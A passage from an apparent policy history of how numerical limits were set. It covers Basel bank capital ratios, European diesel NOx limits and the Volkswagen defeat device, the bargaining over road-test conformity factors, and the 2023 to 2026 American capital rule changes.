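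The accord's share of the improvement is harder to determine. Between 1985 and 1993, 581 of those American banks failed, so ratios at the bottom rose partly because many of the weakest banks had disappeared. In 1991 Congress also passed a law under which regulators restrict a bank more tightly as its capital falls. To count as well capitalised under its rules, a bank needed total capital of 10 percent of risk-weighted assets, so many American banks had a reason to aim higher than 8. Large international banks elsewhere also held much more than the minimum. Jackson and colleagues suggest that these banks needed the extra capital to trade in markets where other banks would deal only with financially strong partners.

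A bank below the limit could raise new capital or, often more quickly, reduce its risk-weighted assets. If it replaced $100 million of maturing company loans with government bonds, it needed $8 million less capital, even though its total assets had not changed. Business lending in the United States weakened in the early 1990s while banks bought more government bonds, as one would expect if the accord encouraged this switch. But a recession began in 1990, so companies also wanted to borrow less, and economists disagreed about how much the new ratio had contributed.

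Meeting the limit did not prevent banking crises. Jackson and colleagues cite a 1998 International Monetary Fund study of 53 countries, in which four members of the Basel Committee and 20 other countries had financial crises after 1988. The accord dealt mainly with the risk that borrowers fail to repay, and it largely left other risks, such as changes in interest rates, to national supervisors. The Committee began to fill those gaps in 1996, when it also first let banks use their own risk models to calculate part of the capital they needed.

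## European diesel limits, 1992 to 2026: met in the laboratory and exceeded on the road

Between 2000 and 2014, European lawmakers cut the limit on nitrogen oxide emissions from new diesel cars by 84 percent. Emissions on the road fell by much less. Authorities checked compliance in a laboratory, and cars that passed there often emitted several times the limit in ordinary traffic.

The limits come from the Euro standards, a series that began in 1992. The first two standards capped nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons together. In 2000, Euro 3 set a separate nitrogen oxide limit of 500 milligrams per kilometre. Later standards lowered it to 250 in 2005 (Euro 4), 180 in 2009 (Euro 5) and 80 in 2014 (Euro 6). Lawmakers adopted the Euro 6 limits in 2007 based on the technology then available, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and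 of the Council* (2023).

### A test that every engineer knew in advance

To test a new model for approval, a technician drove a car on rollers through the New European Driving Cycle, which set the speed for every second. The cycle repeated a slow urban pattern four times and finished with one faster stretch. It covered 11 kilometres in just under 20 minutes and briefly reached 120 kilometres per hour. At one point the car took 26 seconds to get from a standstill to 50 kilometres per hour, which is slower than most drivers accelerate. The laboratory was kept between 20 and 30°C.

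A fixed test cycle makes results comparable, but it also lets engineers know exactly when the car has to be clean. One common device for removing nitrogen oxides, a trap, stores the gas and needs regular bursts of extra fuel to clear it. Another sprays a urea solution into the exhaust from a tank that someone has to refill. A company could save fuel or urea by running these systems less outside the test conditions.

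*Framework for the assessment of PEMS (Portable Emissions Measurement Systems) uncertainty* (Giechaskiel, Clairotte and colleagues, 2018) collected road measurements from several studies. The last column shows the ratios from that paper multiplied by the limits. These figures are approximate because the studies used different cars and routes.

| Standard | Limit (mg/km) | Typical road emissions, relative to the limit | Implied road emissions (mg/km) |
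|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 3 | 500 | 2 times | 1,000 |
| Euro 5 | 180 | 3 to 4 times | 540 to 720 |
| Euro 6, cars from 2012 to 2015 | 80 | 3 to 7 times | 240 to 560 |

On these figures, road emissions fell by 44 to 76 percent while the limit fell by 84 percent. The limits made diesel cars cleaner, but the gap between test and road emissions widened with each new limit.

Specialists knew about the gap before the public did. The International Council on Clean Transportation, or ICCT (2014), a research group, analysed 97 trips by 15 recent diesel cars, covering 6,400 kilometres. Nearly all the organisations that supplied its European data were also helping the European Commission to design a road test. In October 2015, *Proceed and adopt the second RDE package in November 2015* (2015), by the campaign group Transport & Environment, reported that only one Euro 6 diesel in ten met the limit on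 the road and that average emissions were nearly five times the limit. Campaigners have reason to choose the worst figures, but the European Commission (2015) also put the average at five times the limit, an excess of 400 percent.

### Three cars in California

The ICCT also commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars in the United States, where the limit for these models was equivalent to about 43 milligrams per kilometre. The university's researchers fitted each car with portable instruments and drove it over five Californian routes, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State.

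- Car A, which had a trap, emitted 15 to 35 times the limit.
- Car B, which used urea, emitted 5 to 20 times the limit on the five routes and averaged 6 times on the long drive.
- Car C, which also used urea, stayed at or below the limit except on the mountain road, where it emitted about 10 times as much.

Cars A and B then passed the official American test cycle in a California state laboratory, emitting 22 and 16 milligrams per kilometre. A fault was unlikely, because the researchers had checked all three cars' computers for error codes. They had also started the road tests with warm engines, which should have lowered the readings. Thompson and colleagues warned that three cars were too small a sample to show much about diesels in general. But car C showed that a urea system could keep a car within the limit on most roads.

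WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed that Cars A and B were Volkswagens. The results led the EPA and California's regulators to investigate, and they found software that recognised an emissions test and switched the emission controls fully on only during the test. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts emissions in normal driving at up to 40 times the standard. On 18 September 2015 the EPA formally accused the company of breaking the Clean Air Act. This first accusation covered four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

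### Illegal software and legal tuning

Software that recognises a test is a "defeat device", which both American and European law prohibited. But a carmaker could exceed the limit on European roads without one, by tuning an engine for the gentle acceleration and mild temperatures of the official test cycle and letting emissions rise at higher speeds or under harder acceleration. Before 2017, no European approval test would have detected this.

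The hardest cases were "thermal windows", settings that weaken emission controls when the air is colder or warmer than in a laboratory. European law allowed manufacturers to do this where it was necessary to protect the engine from damage, and they relied on that exception. Giechaskiel and colleagues still classify thermal windows as defeat devices.

Road measurements show how much a car emits but not why, so nobody can say precisely how much of the European gap came from fraud and how much from tuning. If nine out of ten Euro 6 diesels were over the limit, Volkswagen's software cannot explain most of the gap. It would probably still have been large without fraud, because the law rewarded companies for cutting emissions in the test rather than on the road. Regulators faced a related problem with banks that calculate their own risk weights.

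### A test on the road

The Commission had set up a working group on road testing in 2011, four years before the Volkswagen disclosure. In the test it developed, instruments on the car measure the concentration of nitrogen oxides and the flow of exhaust second by second. Testers add up the total and divide it by the distance driven. The result must not exceed

road limit = conformity factor × laboratory limit

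The conformity factor is a multiplier meant to allow for the error of portable instruments. With a factor of 1.5, a diesel car subject to a limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre may emit 120.

Member states first bargained over the driving conditions for the road test. The European Commission's *Minutes of the 43rd meeting of the Technical Committee* (2014) record Italy rejecting tests at −7°C. The Commission proposed a top speed of 145 kilometres per hour. Germany preferred a higher one because many of its drivers go faster, and the Netherlands wanted a high speed so that companies could not switch off emission controls above it. The committee approved the procedure in May 2015 and left the limits for later, according to DieselNet's *EU's TCMV votes to adopt Real Driving Emissions test procedure* (2015). The road test therefore predated the scandal, though the scandal made further delay embarrassing.

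### How 1.6 became 2.1

On 28 October 2015, less than six weeks after the EPA's announcement, the committee met to settle the factor. The Commission asked for 1.6 at first and 1.2 from 2019. The European Commission's *Final minutes of the 51st meeting of the Technical Committee* (2015) set out what each government wanted, and the table gives a selection.

| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
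| Denmark | 1.4 | 1.18 |
| Commission | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| France | below 2 | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| United Kingdom | 2.2 | not stated |
| Spain | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Sweden | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Poland | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Czech Republic | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Romania | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| **Adopted** | **2.1** | **1.5** |

Seven other delegations, including Ireland and Portugal, supported the Commission's proposal. Romania argued that a stricter factor would reduce pollution only slightly more than a lenient one, and said its own figures were negotiable. Germany wanted a higher factor but did not specify one.

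The chairman then offered 2.1 and 1.5. Most governments thought this too strict, and it failed to win a majority. His next offer was 2.1, followed by a factor of 1.0 with a "measurement tolerance" of 0.5. This allowed the same emissions as 1.5, and the committee adopted it. But the new text also included real concessions. It let companies keep their emission-control strategies confidential and again allowed a further correction for driving conditions. The Commission had also given up its earlier dates. Its proposal required every new car to meet the first step by September 2018, and the compromise moved that deadline to September 2019.

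The minutes contain no calculation that leads to 2.1. The chairman may have split the difference between the Commission's 1.6 and the 2.5 that several governments requested, since the midpoint is 2.05.

Carmakers had no vote, but their European association, ACEA, asked for a "robust but realistic" two-step package in *Auto industry calls for a balanced real driving emissions proposal* (2015). Slovenia and Latvia told the committee to consider the industry's position, and Spain said its own figures balanced the interests of manufacturers and the environment. The minutes show governments making the industry's case, but not how far companies had persuaded them to do so.

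### What the instruments justified

That same month, the Commission's own scientists at the Joint Research Centre had estimated that portable instruments justified a margin of up to 0.3, or a factor of 1.3. *Real driving emissions* (Giechaskiel, Clairotte and colleagues, 2018) attributes 0.1 of this to the accuracy of the gas analysers, flow meters and speed signals, and 0.2 to an allowance for drift, the tendency of an analyser's readings to wander during a long drive. Laboratories largely avoid drift because they collect the exhaust in bags and measure it once at the end.

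The same report accounts for the adopted margin of 0.5 by adding 0.2 for the worst case, in which the analyser drifts as far as the rules allow from the start of the test. It also points out that drift matters more for engines above 3 litres, which the first estimate had left out. Both points are technically reasonable, but the explanation probably came after the number, because the Commission had asked for a margin of only 0.2 on the day of the vote and the minutes do not mention a worst case. Even if the full 0.5 is accepted, 0.6 of the 2.1 remains, or 48 milligrams per kilometre, which gave manufacturers time to adapt.

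The margin also determines who bears the risk of measurement error. Portable instruments can read too low as well as too high, yet the whole margin favours the manufacturer. A car that truly emits 110 milligrams per kilometre passes a 120 milligram limit, although it is well over 80. The scientists wanted no clean car to fail because of a faulty reading, and they accepted that some dirty cars would pass.

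The 2015 compromise required the Commission to review the margin every year, and this worked fairly well. Instrument makers supported halving the permitted drift. The 2017 review calculated a margin of 0.24 to 0.43, and the Commission adopted the top figure. DieselNet's *JRC releases updated assessment on PEMS measurement uncertainty* (2021) reports that the Commission's scientists suggested 0.32 in 2020, and then 0.23. The Euro 6e revision cut the margin further, to 0.10, starting in September 2023, according to DieselNet's *EU TCMV approves Euro 6e amendments*. New types of diesel car could then emit up to 88 milligrams per kilometre on the road.

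### The cities' lawsuit

Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which restricted traffic to reduce pollution, sued the Commission over the factors and won in December 2018. *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris* (General Court of the European Union, 2018) explains that the Commission had no power to change the 80 milligram limit through a test procedure, because the limit was an essential part of a law passed by Parliament and the member states. The judges accepted that technical constraints might justify some adjustment, but said this difference was so large that nobody could tell whether a car met the Euro 6 limit. They let the factors stand temporarily to avoid legal confusion.

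In 2019 the Commission asked lawmakers to put the conformity factor into the law itself. Member states backed a factor of 1.43 that December and insisted on keeping the decision political, according to Agence Europe's *Dieselgate, Member States want to maintain control of conformity factor*.

In January 2022 the EU's highest court overturned the cities' victory. It ruled that the rule did not directly concern the cities, because they could still restrict traffic, and that they therefore had no right to sue (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court*, 2022). The court did not decide whether the Commission had been entitled to loosen the limit.

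### Cleaner new cars and an unchanged limit

The road test appears to have worked. In 2021 the Commission credited it with a "major decrease" in emissions from all new types of vehicle, in a statement carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Clean Mobility*. The Commission was judging its own policy, but the claim is plausible because a model that emitted five times the limit on the road could no longer be approved. Diesels approved under the old rules will remain in use for years.

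In November 2022 the Commission proposed a new Euro 7 standard with stricter limits and tougher test conditions. The Commission also argued that portable instruments had become accurate enough to do without conformity factors. Several governments objected that the cost to manufacturers would be disproportionate to the environmental benefit, and in 2023 the member states returned the exhaust limits for cars almost entirely to Euro 6 levels and the road test to its Euro 6e form.

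The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024), therefore keeps the diesel limit for nitrogen oxides at 80 milligrams per kilometre. For lorries, it sets the conformity factor at 1.0 but allows 260 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour on the road, compared with 200 in the laboratory, which is equivalent to a factor of 1.3.

Most of what Euro 7 adds for cars concerns other pollutants and what happens after approval. Exhaust particle counts must include particles down to 10 nanometres across, instead of 23. Brake particles are limited for the first time, to 3 milligrams per kilometre for battery-electric cars and 7 for most others until the end of 2029. Lawmakers also decided to limit tyre wear but left the table of limits blank for later negotiators to fill in. Cars must meet the exhaust limits for 160,000 kilometres or eight years, and slightly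 looser ones for a further period. The law bans manipulation devices, and authorities are to interpret the term broadly.

Euro 7 has applied to newly approved types of car since 29 November 2026 and will cover all new cars a year later, according to The Portugal Brief's *From 29 November, Europe Starts Counting the Particles* (2026). Each car must carry sensors that continuously monitor its exhaust and warn the driver when the emission controls need repair. Some governments wanted to drop this requirement because they doubted that suitable sensors existed or would last.

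## Bank capital ratios since 2004: recalculated after a crisis and still disputed

In 2004, bank supervisors let large banks do part of the risk measurement themselves, whereas European carmakers had tuned their engines to a test that regulators wrote. The Basel Committee's second accord, Basel II, kept the 8 percent capital ratio agreed in 1988 but changed how a bank could calculate its risk-weighted assets.

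The 1988 accord gave every loan to a company the same weight. Under Basel II, a bank with its supervisor's approval could use its own estimates of how many borrowers would default and, in some cases, how much it would lose when they did. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) describes such estimates as "primary inputs to the capital calculation". A formula turned them into a capital requirement. According to Zimper, the official aim was for banks to absorb a year's losses with 99.9 percent confidence, so losses should exceed capital only one year in a thousand.

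For a home mortgage, the formula comes to

capital = L × (D − p)

Here p is the share of borrowers who default in an average year, D is the share who would default in the worst year in a thousand, and L is the fraction of a defaulted loan that the bank does not recover. The bank estimates p and L. D is calculated from p and a fixed assumption about how strongly borrowers tend to get into financial trouble at the same time.

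Suppose a bank estimates p at 1 percent and L at 20 percent. The formula gives a D of about 11 percent, so the bank needs $2 of capital for every $100 of mortgages, half of what the 1988 accord required. If the bank halves its estimate of p, D falls to 6.7 percent and the requirement to about $1.25. Banks therefore gained from optimistic estimates, and supervisors had data from few bad years to challenge those estimates.

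The 99.9 percent standard affected how much capital each loan needed relative to other loans, but the Basel Committee still based the total for the banking system on the 1988 requirement. In a draft, the Basel Committee (2003) proposed that banks using their own models hold at least 90 percent of the old requirement in the first year and 80 percent in the second. The 2004 text added that the Committee might multiply the models' results by a scaling factor to "broadly maintain" total minimum capital, and it later did so with a factor of 1.06.

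### Sound ratios and thin capital

Low risk weights let a bank report a healthy ratio with very little capital. If a bank's assets have an average weight of 25 percent, a ratio of 8 percent requires capital of only 2 percent of total assets. A loss of 2 percent on those assets then wipes out that capital, even if the bank rated them as safe using its own models.

Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, won approval for its risk models in June 2007 and announced a higher dividend the next month. The economist Hyun Song Shin calculated that its assets were then 58 times its equity, so equity was 1.7 percent of assets. In September, depositors queued to withdraw their money. Northern Rock failed because lenders stopped funding it. Its mortgages had not yet lost much, but such thin equity gave lenders little reason to keep funding it.

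Figures for larger groups of banks show the same pattern. The Basel Committee's *Calibrating regulatory minimum capital requirements and capital buffers* (2010) compares banks that failed, needed a rescue or sold themselves under stress with banks that did not. At the end of 2006, in countries without a limit on total leverage, tier 1 capital averaged 2.8 percent of total assets at six stressed banks and 5.3 percent at 41 other banks. Risk-weighted ratios distinguished the two groups much less well. Only the ratio that counted the strictest form of equity was significantly lower at the stressed banks, and only in one of two samples.

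Six banks is a small group, and the gap was narrower in a larger sample, at 3.0 against 3.7 percent. When that sample also included countries that already limited leverage, such as the United States, the difference in tier 1 capital was small enough that it could have been due to chance. So a plain ratio of capital to assets would have been a useful but unreliable warning in 2006.

### The 2010 calculation

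After the crisis, the Committee asked a working group chaired by Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to estimate from past losses how much capital banks needed. Nobody had done this kind of calibration for the 8 percent ratio. The group looked first at the minimum, which it defined as enough capital for creditors to regard a bank as viable.

1. Supervisors in seven countries divided each bank's profit or loss in each period, usually a year, by its risk-weighted assets.
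2. They ranked the results and found the loss that banks exceeded only 1 percent of the time.
3. Among large banks, that loss averaged 3.2 percent of risk-weighted assets across the national samples, with a median of 4.0 percent.
4. In some samples even the result at that point was a profit. Without those, the average was 4.0 percent and the median 4.9 percent.

The Committee set the minimum at 4.5 percent, midway between the last two figures. It counted only common equity, the simplest form of shareholders' money, because investors had trusted little else during the crisis. The working group had not recommended a number and had warned that no single model could give the right answer.

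The choice of 1 percent mattered a great deal. Basel II had aimed at one year in a thousand, and the group acknowledged that much work on bank capital uses that standard or a stricter one. The group could not use such a standard because most samples had only 200 to 600 observations, too few to estimate a one-in-a-thousand loss. The median of the single worst losses was 5.1 percent, but one reached 41.5 percent. Losses also continue from one year into the next. In the one country with quarterly data, losses over two years were 20 to 35 percent larger than over one.

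The Committee also wanted a buffer above the minimum that banks could use up in a severe downturn. The working group added up profits and losses at 73 large banks from mid-2007 to the end of 2009. Fifty-three made money over the period. The other 20 lost an average of 4.6 percent of their risk-weighted assets before tax, with a median of 2.5 percent. Stress tests, which project losses in an imagined recession, gave similar results. Where they projected a fall in capital, the median fall was just under 3 percent.

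The Committee chose 2.5 percent for the buffer, which equals the median pre-tax loss among loss-making banks, so half of those banks had lost more. The buffer is small compared with the 7 to 12 percent that the group estimated banks would have needed to absorb their losses and keep lending at a reasonable rate.

Several flaws in the data made these losses look too low. Governments had rescued some banks before their losses peaked, and banks that failed outright often dropped out of the samples. However, changes to the rules made the new ratios stricter than the comparison suggests. The Committee was raising many risk weights, so a given loss would be a smaller percentage of the new risk-weighted assets, and the new rules might also reduce banks' losses. The group listed these problems but did not estimate their net effect.

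The resulting accord, Basel III, set these ratios, as the Basel Committee presented them:

| Share of risk-weighted assets | Common equity | Tier 1 capital | Total capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 4.5% | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| With the buffer | 7.0% | 8.5% | 10.5% |

The minimums in the upper row are limits, while the figures in the lower row are thresholds, and a bank that falls below one of them must restrict dividends and bonuses until it has rebuilt its capital. National authorities can raise these thresholds by up to 2.5 percentage points in a credit boom. The minimum for total capital again stayed at 8 percent, but much more of it now had to be common equity, of which the earlier rules had in effect required only 2 percent.

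### Costs, bargaining and the leverage ratio

Hirtle wrote in Liberty Street Economics (2011), the New York Fed's blog, that besides loss data, the Committee considered long-run costs and benefits, the short-term cost of the transition and the effect on individual banks.

The Committee's official study of long-run costs and benefits, published in August 2010, supported a higher ratio than 7 percent. It estimated that each extra percentage point of capital would raise interest rates on loans by about 0.13 points and lower yearly output by about 0.09 percent. Its central estimate of the cost of a banking crisis was 63 percent of one year's output, spread over many years. An extra point of capital is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of a crisis by at least

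0.09 ÷ 63 = 0.0014

or 0.14 percentage points. If the economy recovers fully after a crisis, the cost falls to 19 percent of a year's output, and the extra capital has to lower the chance by about 0.47 points. The study concluded that there was considerable room to raise requirements before the costs exceeded the benefits.

The Institute of International Finance, which represents large banks, made a much gloomier forecast in June 2010. It predicted that the planned reforms would leave output in the United States, the euro area and Japan about 3 percent lower by 2015. Governments also disagreed. The United States, Britain and Switzerland favoured strict ratios, while Germany worried about banks that relied on kinds of capital the new rules would exclude. When central bank governors and heads of supervision announced a partial agreement in July, one country, widely reported to be Germany, reserved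 its position until it had seen the numbers and the timetable.

The September compromise gave reluctant countries more time. Banks had until 2015 to reach the 4.5 percent minimum and until 2019 to build the full buffer. They could phase out older forms of capital over ten years, starting in 2013. The loss data can explain why the minimum was near 4.5 percent, but the eight-year wait for the full requirement came from fear of a credit squeeze and from bargaining.

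Basel III also added a leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights. Tier 1 capital had to be at least 3 percent of a bank's total exposures, including promises that do not appear on its balance sheet, so a bank at the limit could have exposures 33 times its capital. The governors announced the 3 percent figure in July 2010 as a provisional one for testing. The working group had searched for levels that separated stressed banks from others before the crisis, and found them between 3 and 5 percent of assets. But it accepted any level that correctly classified at least half of each group, which a coin toss would do on average. The group called this standard "admittedly arbitrary". It also noted that the range would be lower under the new definitions, so the data did not clearly contradict 3 percent, but they gave it little support.

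### Estimates of the best ratio

Independent economists mostly arrived at much higher ratios. *Optimal bank capital*, by David Miles, Jing Yang and Gilberto Marcheggiano (2013), weighed the cost of more equity against the benefit of fewer crises, using two centuries of data on falls in output. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2017) made a similar comparison in its plan to end bank bailouts, using loan losses from past crises around the world. *The Bankers' New Clothes*, by Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig (2013), used the economics of corporate finance to argue that equity costs society very little. A Bank of England study by Martin Brooke and colleagues (2015) reached a lower figure than the others.

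| Source | Proposed or best ratio | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| Basel III, with the buffer | 7% common equity | Risk-weighted assets |
| Brooke and colleagues | 10–14% tier 1 capital | Risk-weighted assets |
| Miles and colleagues | About 20% equity | Risk-weighted assets |
| Minneapolis Fed | 23.5%, and up to 38% for banks that remain a threat to the whole system | Risk-weighted assets |
| Admati and Hellwig | 20–30% equity | Total assets |

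The gap between the last row and the others is even larger than it looks. The Minneapolis Fed treated 23.5 percent of risk-weighted assets as equivalent to 15 percent of total assets. At that ratio, Admati and Hellwig's range is about 31 to 47 percent of risk-weighted assets.

Much of the disagreement concerns what equity costs. Suppose a bank funds 5 percent of its assets with equity, on which shareholders expect a 15 percent annual return, and the rest with debt at 4 percent. Its average funding cost is 4.55 percent. If it doubles its equity and shareholders still expect 15 percent, the cost rises to 5.1 percent, and borrowers will probably pay some of the difference. But shareholders bear less risk per dollar when the bank has more equity. A theorem that Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller published in 1958 implies that, in a market without taxes or subsidies, shareholders would accept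 9.5 percent and the average cost would stay at 4.55 percent.

The official 2010 study assumed no such adjustment. Miles and colleagues estimated from British bank shares that a little under half of the adjustment occurs, which would put the rise in this example at about 0.3 points. Admati and Hellwig attributed most of the remaining cost to tax rules that favour debt and to the expectation of government rescues. If a bank loses a tax break, its owners pay more to the treasury, so the country as a whole is not poorer by that amount. This is their strongest argument, although it does not show that a bank could raise so much equity quickly without cutting its lending.

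Economists also disagree about how often crises happen and how much damage they do. Permanent damage to output justifies far more capital than a temporary recession does, as the break-even figures above show. Miles and colleagues included rare disasters, which raised their estimate of how much capital banks need. Brooke and colleagues assumed that new powers to wind up failing banks and impose losses on their creditors would make crises less frequent and less costly. If those powers fail in a crisis, their estimate is too low.

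Banks reply that these calculations ignore lending that moves elsewhere. They argue that higher capital requirements make loans more expensive, push business to lightly regulated funds and private lenders, and help foreign competitors. *Courting Crisis* (Kress, 2026) disputes all of this. American banks' share of credit rose between 2011 and 2016 while they were raising capital, and they earned more than European banks despite higher requirements. These facts count against the predictions of severe damage, but they do not isolate the effect of capital, because the American economy also recovered faster than Europe's. Kress, who once worked on bank policy at the Federal Reserve, was writing to oppose a cut in requirements.

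The estimates are too far apart to identify one best ratio. But every independent estimate in the table, even the one most favourable to banks, is above 7 percent, and American regulators have long required their largest banks to hold more than that.

### The American reversal, 2023 to 2026

In 2017 the Basel Committee completed Basel III with a limit on how far banks could reduce their risk-weighted assets by using internal models. The total could not fall below 72.5 percent of the figure produced by standard weights. Countries still had to write this into their own rules. American regulators proposed to do so in July 2023, a few months after Silicon Valley Bank and two other sizeable banks had failed. Silicon Valley Bank had reported strong ratios because accounting rules let it leave out losses on bonds that it said it would hold to maturity.

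The 2023 plan would have raised common equity requirements for the affected banks by 16 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). This would turn a 10 percent requirement into 11.6 percent. Banking Dive reported that the increase would have been 19 percent for the very largest banks. Banks campaigned hard against the plan. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026), attributes the plan's failure to opposition from Congress, the industry and the Federal Reserve's own governors. In a September 2024 speech, Michael Barr, then the Fed's head of supervision, outlined a milder version, which never took effect.

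| Date | Step | Change in common equity requirements |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Formal proposal | +16% for affected banks, +19% for the largest |
| September 2024 | Barr's milder version | +9% for the largest |
| March 2026 | New proposals, with planned changes to stress tests | −4.8% for the largest |
| December 2026 | Final vote expected | No new estimate announced |

In March 2026, under Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, regulators formally withdrew the 2023 plan and issued three new proposals, according to Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026). A staff memo by Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026), *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, breaks down the 4.8 percent cut. The Basel III rules alone would raise requirements for the largest banks by 1.4 percent. Reducing the surcharge on banks whose failure would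 endanger the whole system would lower requirements by 3.8 percent, and changes to stress tests would lower them by another 2.4 percent. The headline figures therefore overstate how much the Basel rules changed, though the total is what matters to banks. Requirements would fall by 5.2 percent for large regional banks and 7.8 percent for smaller ones.

The proposal also ends the American version of Basel II's main experiment, in which the largest banks use their own models to calculate the risk of ordinary loans. The staff found that standard weights were simpler and gave more consistent results. Banks would still use models for trading, but the proposal drops Basel's floor there and makes the standard method a ceiling. If a bank's model gave a requirement of $12 billion and the standard method gave $10 billion, the bank could use $10 billion.

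Bowman said in *Capital rules for the real economy* that officials "did not begin by setting an aggregate 'target' and working backward." That would be the opposite of the Committee's approach in 2004. The staff did use the aggregate as a check, though, comparing it with what requirements would have been without several increases since 2015. The regulators also argued that a common equity ratio of about 12.9 percent, down from 13.4, was within the range that research supports. Kress objected that the range extends to 31 percent and that the regulators gave no principled reason for choosing a point in its lower half.

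Barr, who remained a governor, cast the only vote against the proposals. In his *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026), he counted more than 20 ways they significantly weakened the international accord. He estimated that the proposals and an earlier cut in the leverage limit would together lower the largest banks' tier 1 requirements by 6 percent, or $60 billion. Regulators proposed to weaken the risk-weighted rules less than four months after the Fed approved the earlier cut, whose supporters had said those rules would remain strong.

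In one dispute over the surcharge, the same data supported opposite conclusions. When the Fed designed the surcharge, it wanted short-term borrowing from financial markets, which can vanish in a panic, to make up 20 percent of a bank's risk score. In practice it made up about 30 percent. The staff proposed adjusting the formula to restore the intended 20 percent. Barr replied that banks depended on this funding more than the Fed had expected, so the danger was larger and there was no reason to count it less. The original 20 percent was a judgment about relative importance, so later data could not determine whether to preserve the percentage or the formula.

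The case for another change to the surcharge is better. The surcharge formula uses fixed dollar amounts, so inflation and economic growth push banks' scores up even if their share of the economy stays the same. In a statement published by the Federal Reserve (2026), a governor argued that this had made requirements "excessively stringent". The proposal would adjust the formula every year. Correcting the drift is reasonable, but that does not settle how much of the past increase to undo. Barr saw no basis for the size of the Fed's proposed one-time cut.

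Large banks asked for further reductions before the consultation closed in June (Reuters, *U.S. banks to make final push on capital rule changes*, 2026). Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported the new treatment of short-term funding, but JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America raised concerns about it (Volkova, *Clash of titans*, 2026). In September the Fed approved the stress-test changes by six votes to one, including a rule to average results over two years (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026). On 1 December 2026 Bowman told Congress that she expected the Fed to vote on the final capital rules that month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

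## What the three histories share and what they lead one to expect

The people who set the numbers for radiation, car exhaust and bank capital worked under similar pressures, though the hazards have little in common. The table compares four of their choices rather than three because the history of car emissions has a second episode, the European diesel rules.

| | Radiation workers, 1934 | US cars, 1970 | Bank capital, 1988 | European diesel road tests, 2015 |
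|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 0.2 or 0.1 roentgen a day | 90 percent cut | 8 percent of risk-weighted assets | 2.1 times the laboratory limit |
| Source of the number | Doses of workers who looked healthy, divided by ten | Calculation from clean-air goals, rounded | Ratios that most banks already had, then bargaining | Probably the middle of governments' bids |
| Evidence then available | No visible injuries, nothing on late cancers | Patchy pollution readings and traffic forecasts | Surveys of banks' ratios, no estimate of losses | A study of instrument error that supported 1.3 |
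| Who bargained | Radiologists and physicists, with some equipment makers | Congress, over carmakers' objections | Supervisors from twelve countries, led by the US and Britain | EU governments and the Commission, lobbied by carmakers |
| First revision | 1949–50: 0.3 roentgen a week | 1973: one-year delay and interim limits | 2010: total still 8 percent, but more of it common equity | 2017 review: second-step factor cut from 1.5 to 1.43 |
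| Direction | Tighter | Looser | Tighter | Tighter |
| Trigger | More people exposed, new research, affordable compliance | A court ruling and carmakers' warnings that they could not comply | The financial crisis | Better estimates of instrument error |

Six expectations about new limits and thresholds follow from these histories. They are inferences, and none of the historians or regulators cited so far has proposed them as a set. Four examples from other fields provide a partial check: limits on chemicals in workplace air, the factor of 100 used to set limits on food additives, the one-in-a-million cancer risk and aviation's one-in-a-billion failure rate.

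### 1. The first number will be close to existing practice

Committees that lack good evidence of harm tend to start from what the regulated parties already do, then round that figure or divide it by a safety factor. Mutscheller started from the doses workers were already receiving, and most banks already had ratios of around 7 to 10 percent when supervisors settled on 8 percent. The American car limits are an exception because Congress had lost faith in its earlier approach and chose the number itself. A first limit is therefore most likely to be far from current practice when legislators choose it themselves and distrust whoever would otherwise decide. *Legislating Acceptable Cancer Risk from Exposure to Toxic Chemicals* (Rosenthal, Gray and Graham, 1992) describes later proposals to write numerical cancer risks into US environmental law, in which legislators similarly wanted to leave agencies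 less discretion.

Aviation's number started from an accident rate. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces it to British officials who were certifying the Concorde airliner:

1. They put the rate of severe accidents at about 1 per million flight hours.
2. They estimated that hazards in the aircraft's systems caused 10 percent of these, or 1 per 10 million hours.
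3. They assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 kinds of system failure that could cause a catastrophe. Sharing the allowance equally gave each one 1 per billion hours.

The officials assumed the figure of 100 because adding up every hazard was impractical. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* instead starts from a rate of about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s, which would make the target a quarter of the actual accident rate. The FAA's version fits the dates better because the Concorde standard came earlier.

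Workplace limits fit the expectation best. *The History and Biological Basis of Occupational Exposure Limits for Chemical Agents* (Paustenbach, Cowan and Sahmel, 2011) reports that the hygienists' conference compiled its 1942 list of 63 substances from lists that state agencies already had. The conference warned readers not to treat the figures as recommended safe levels.

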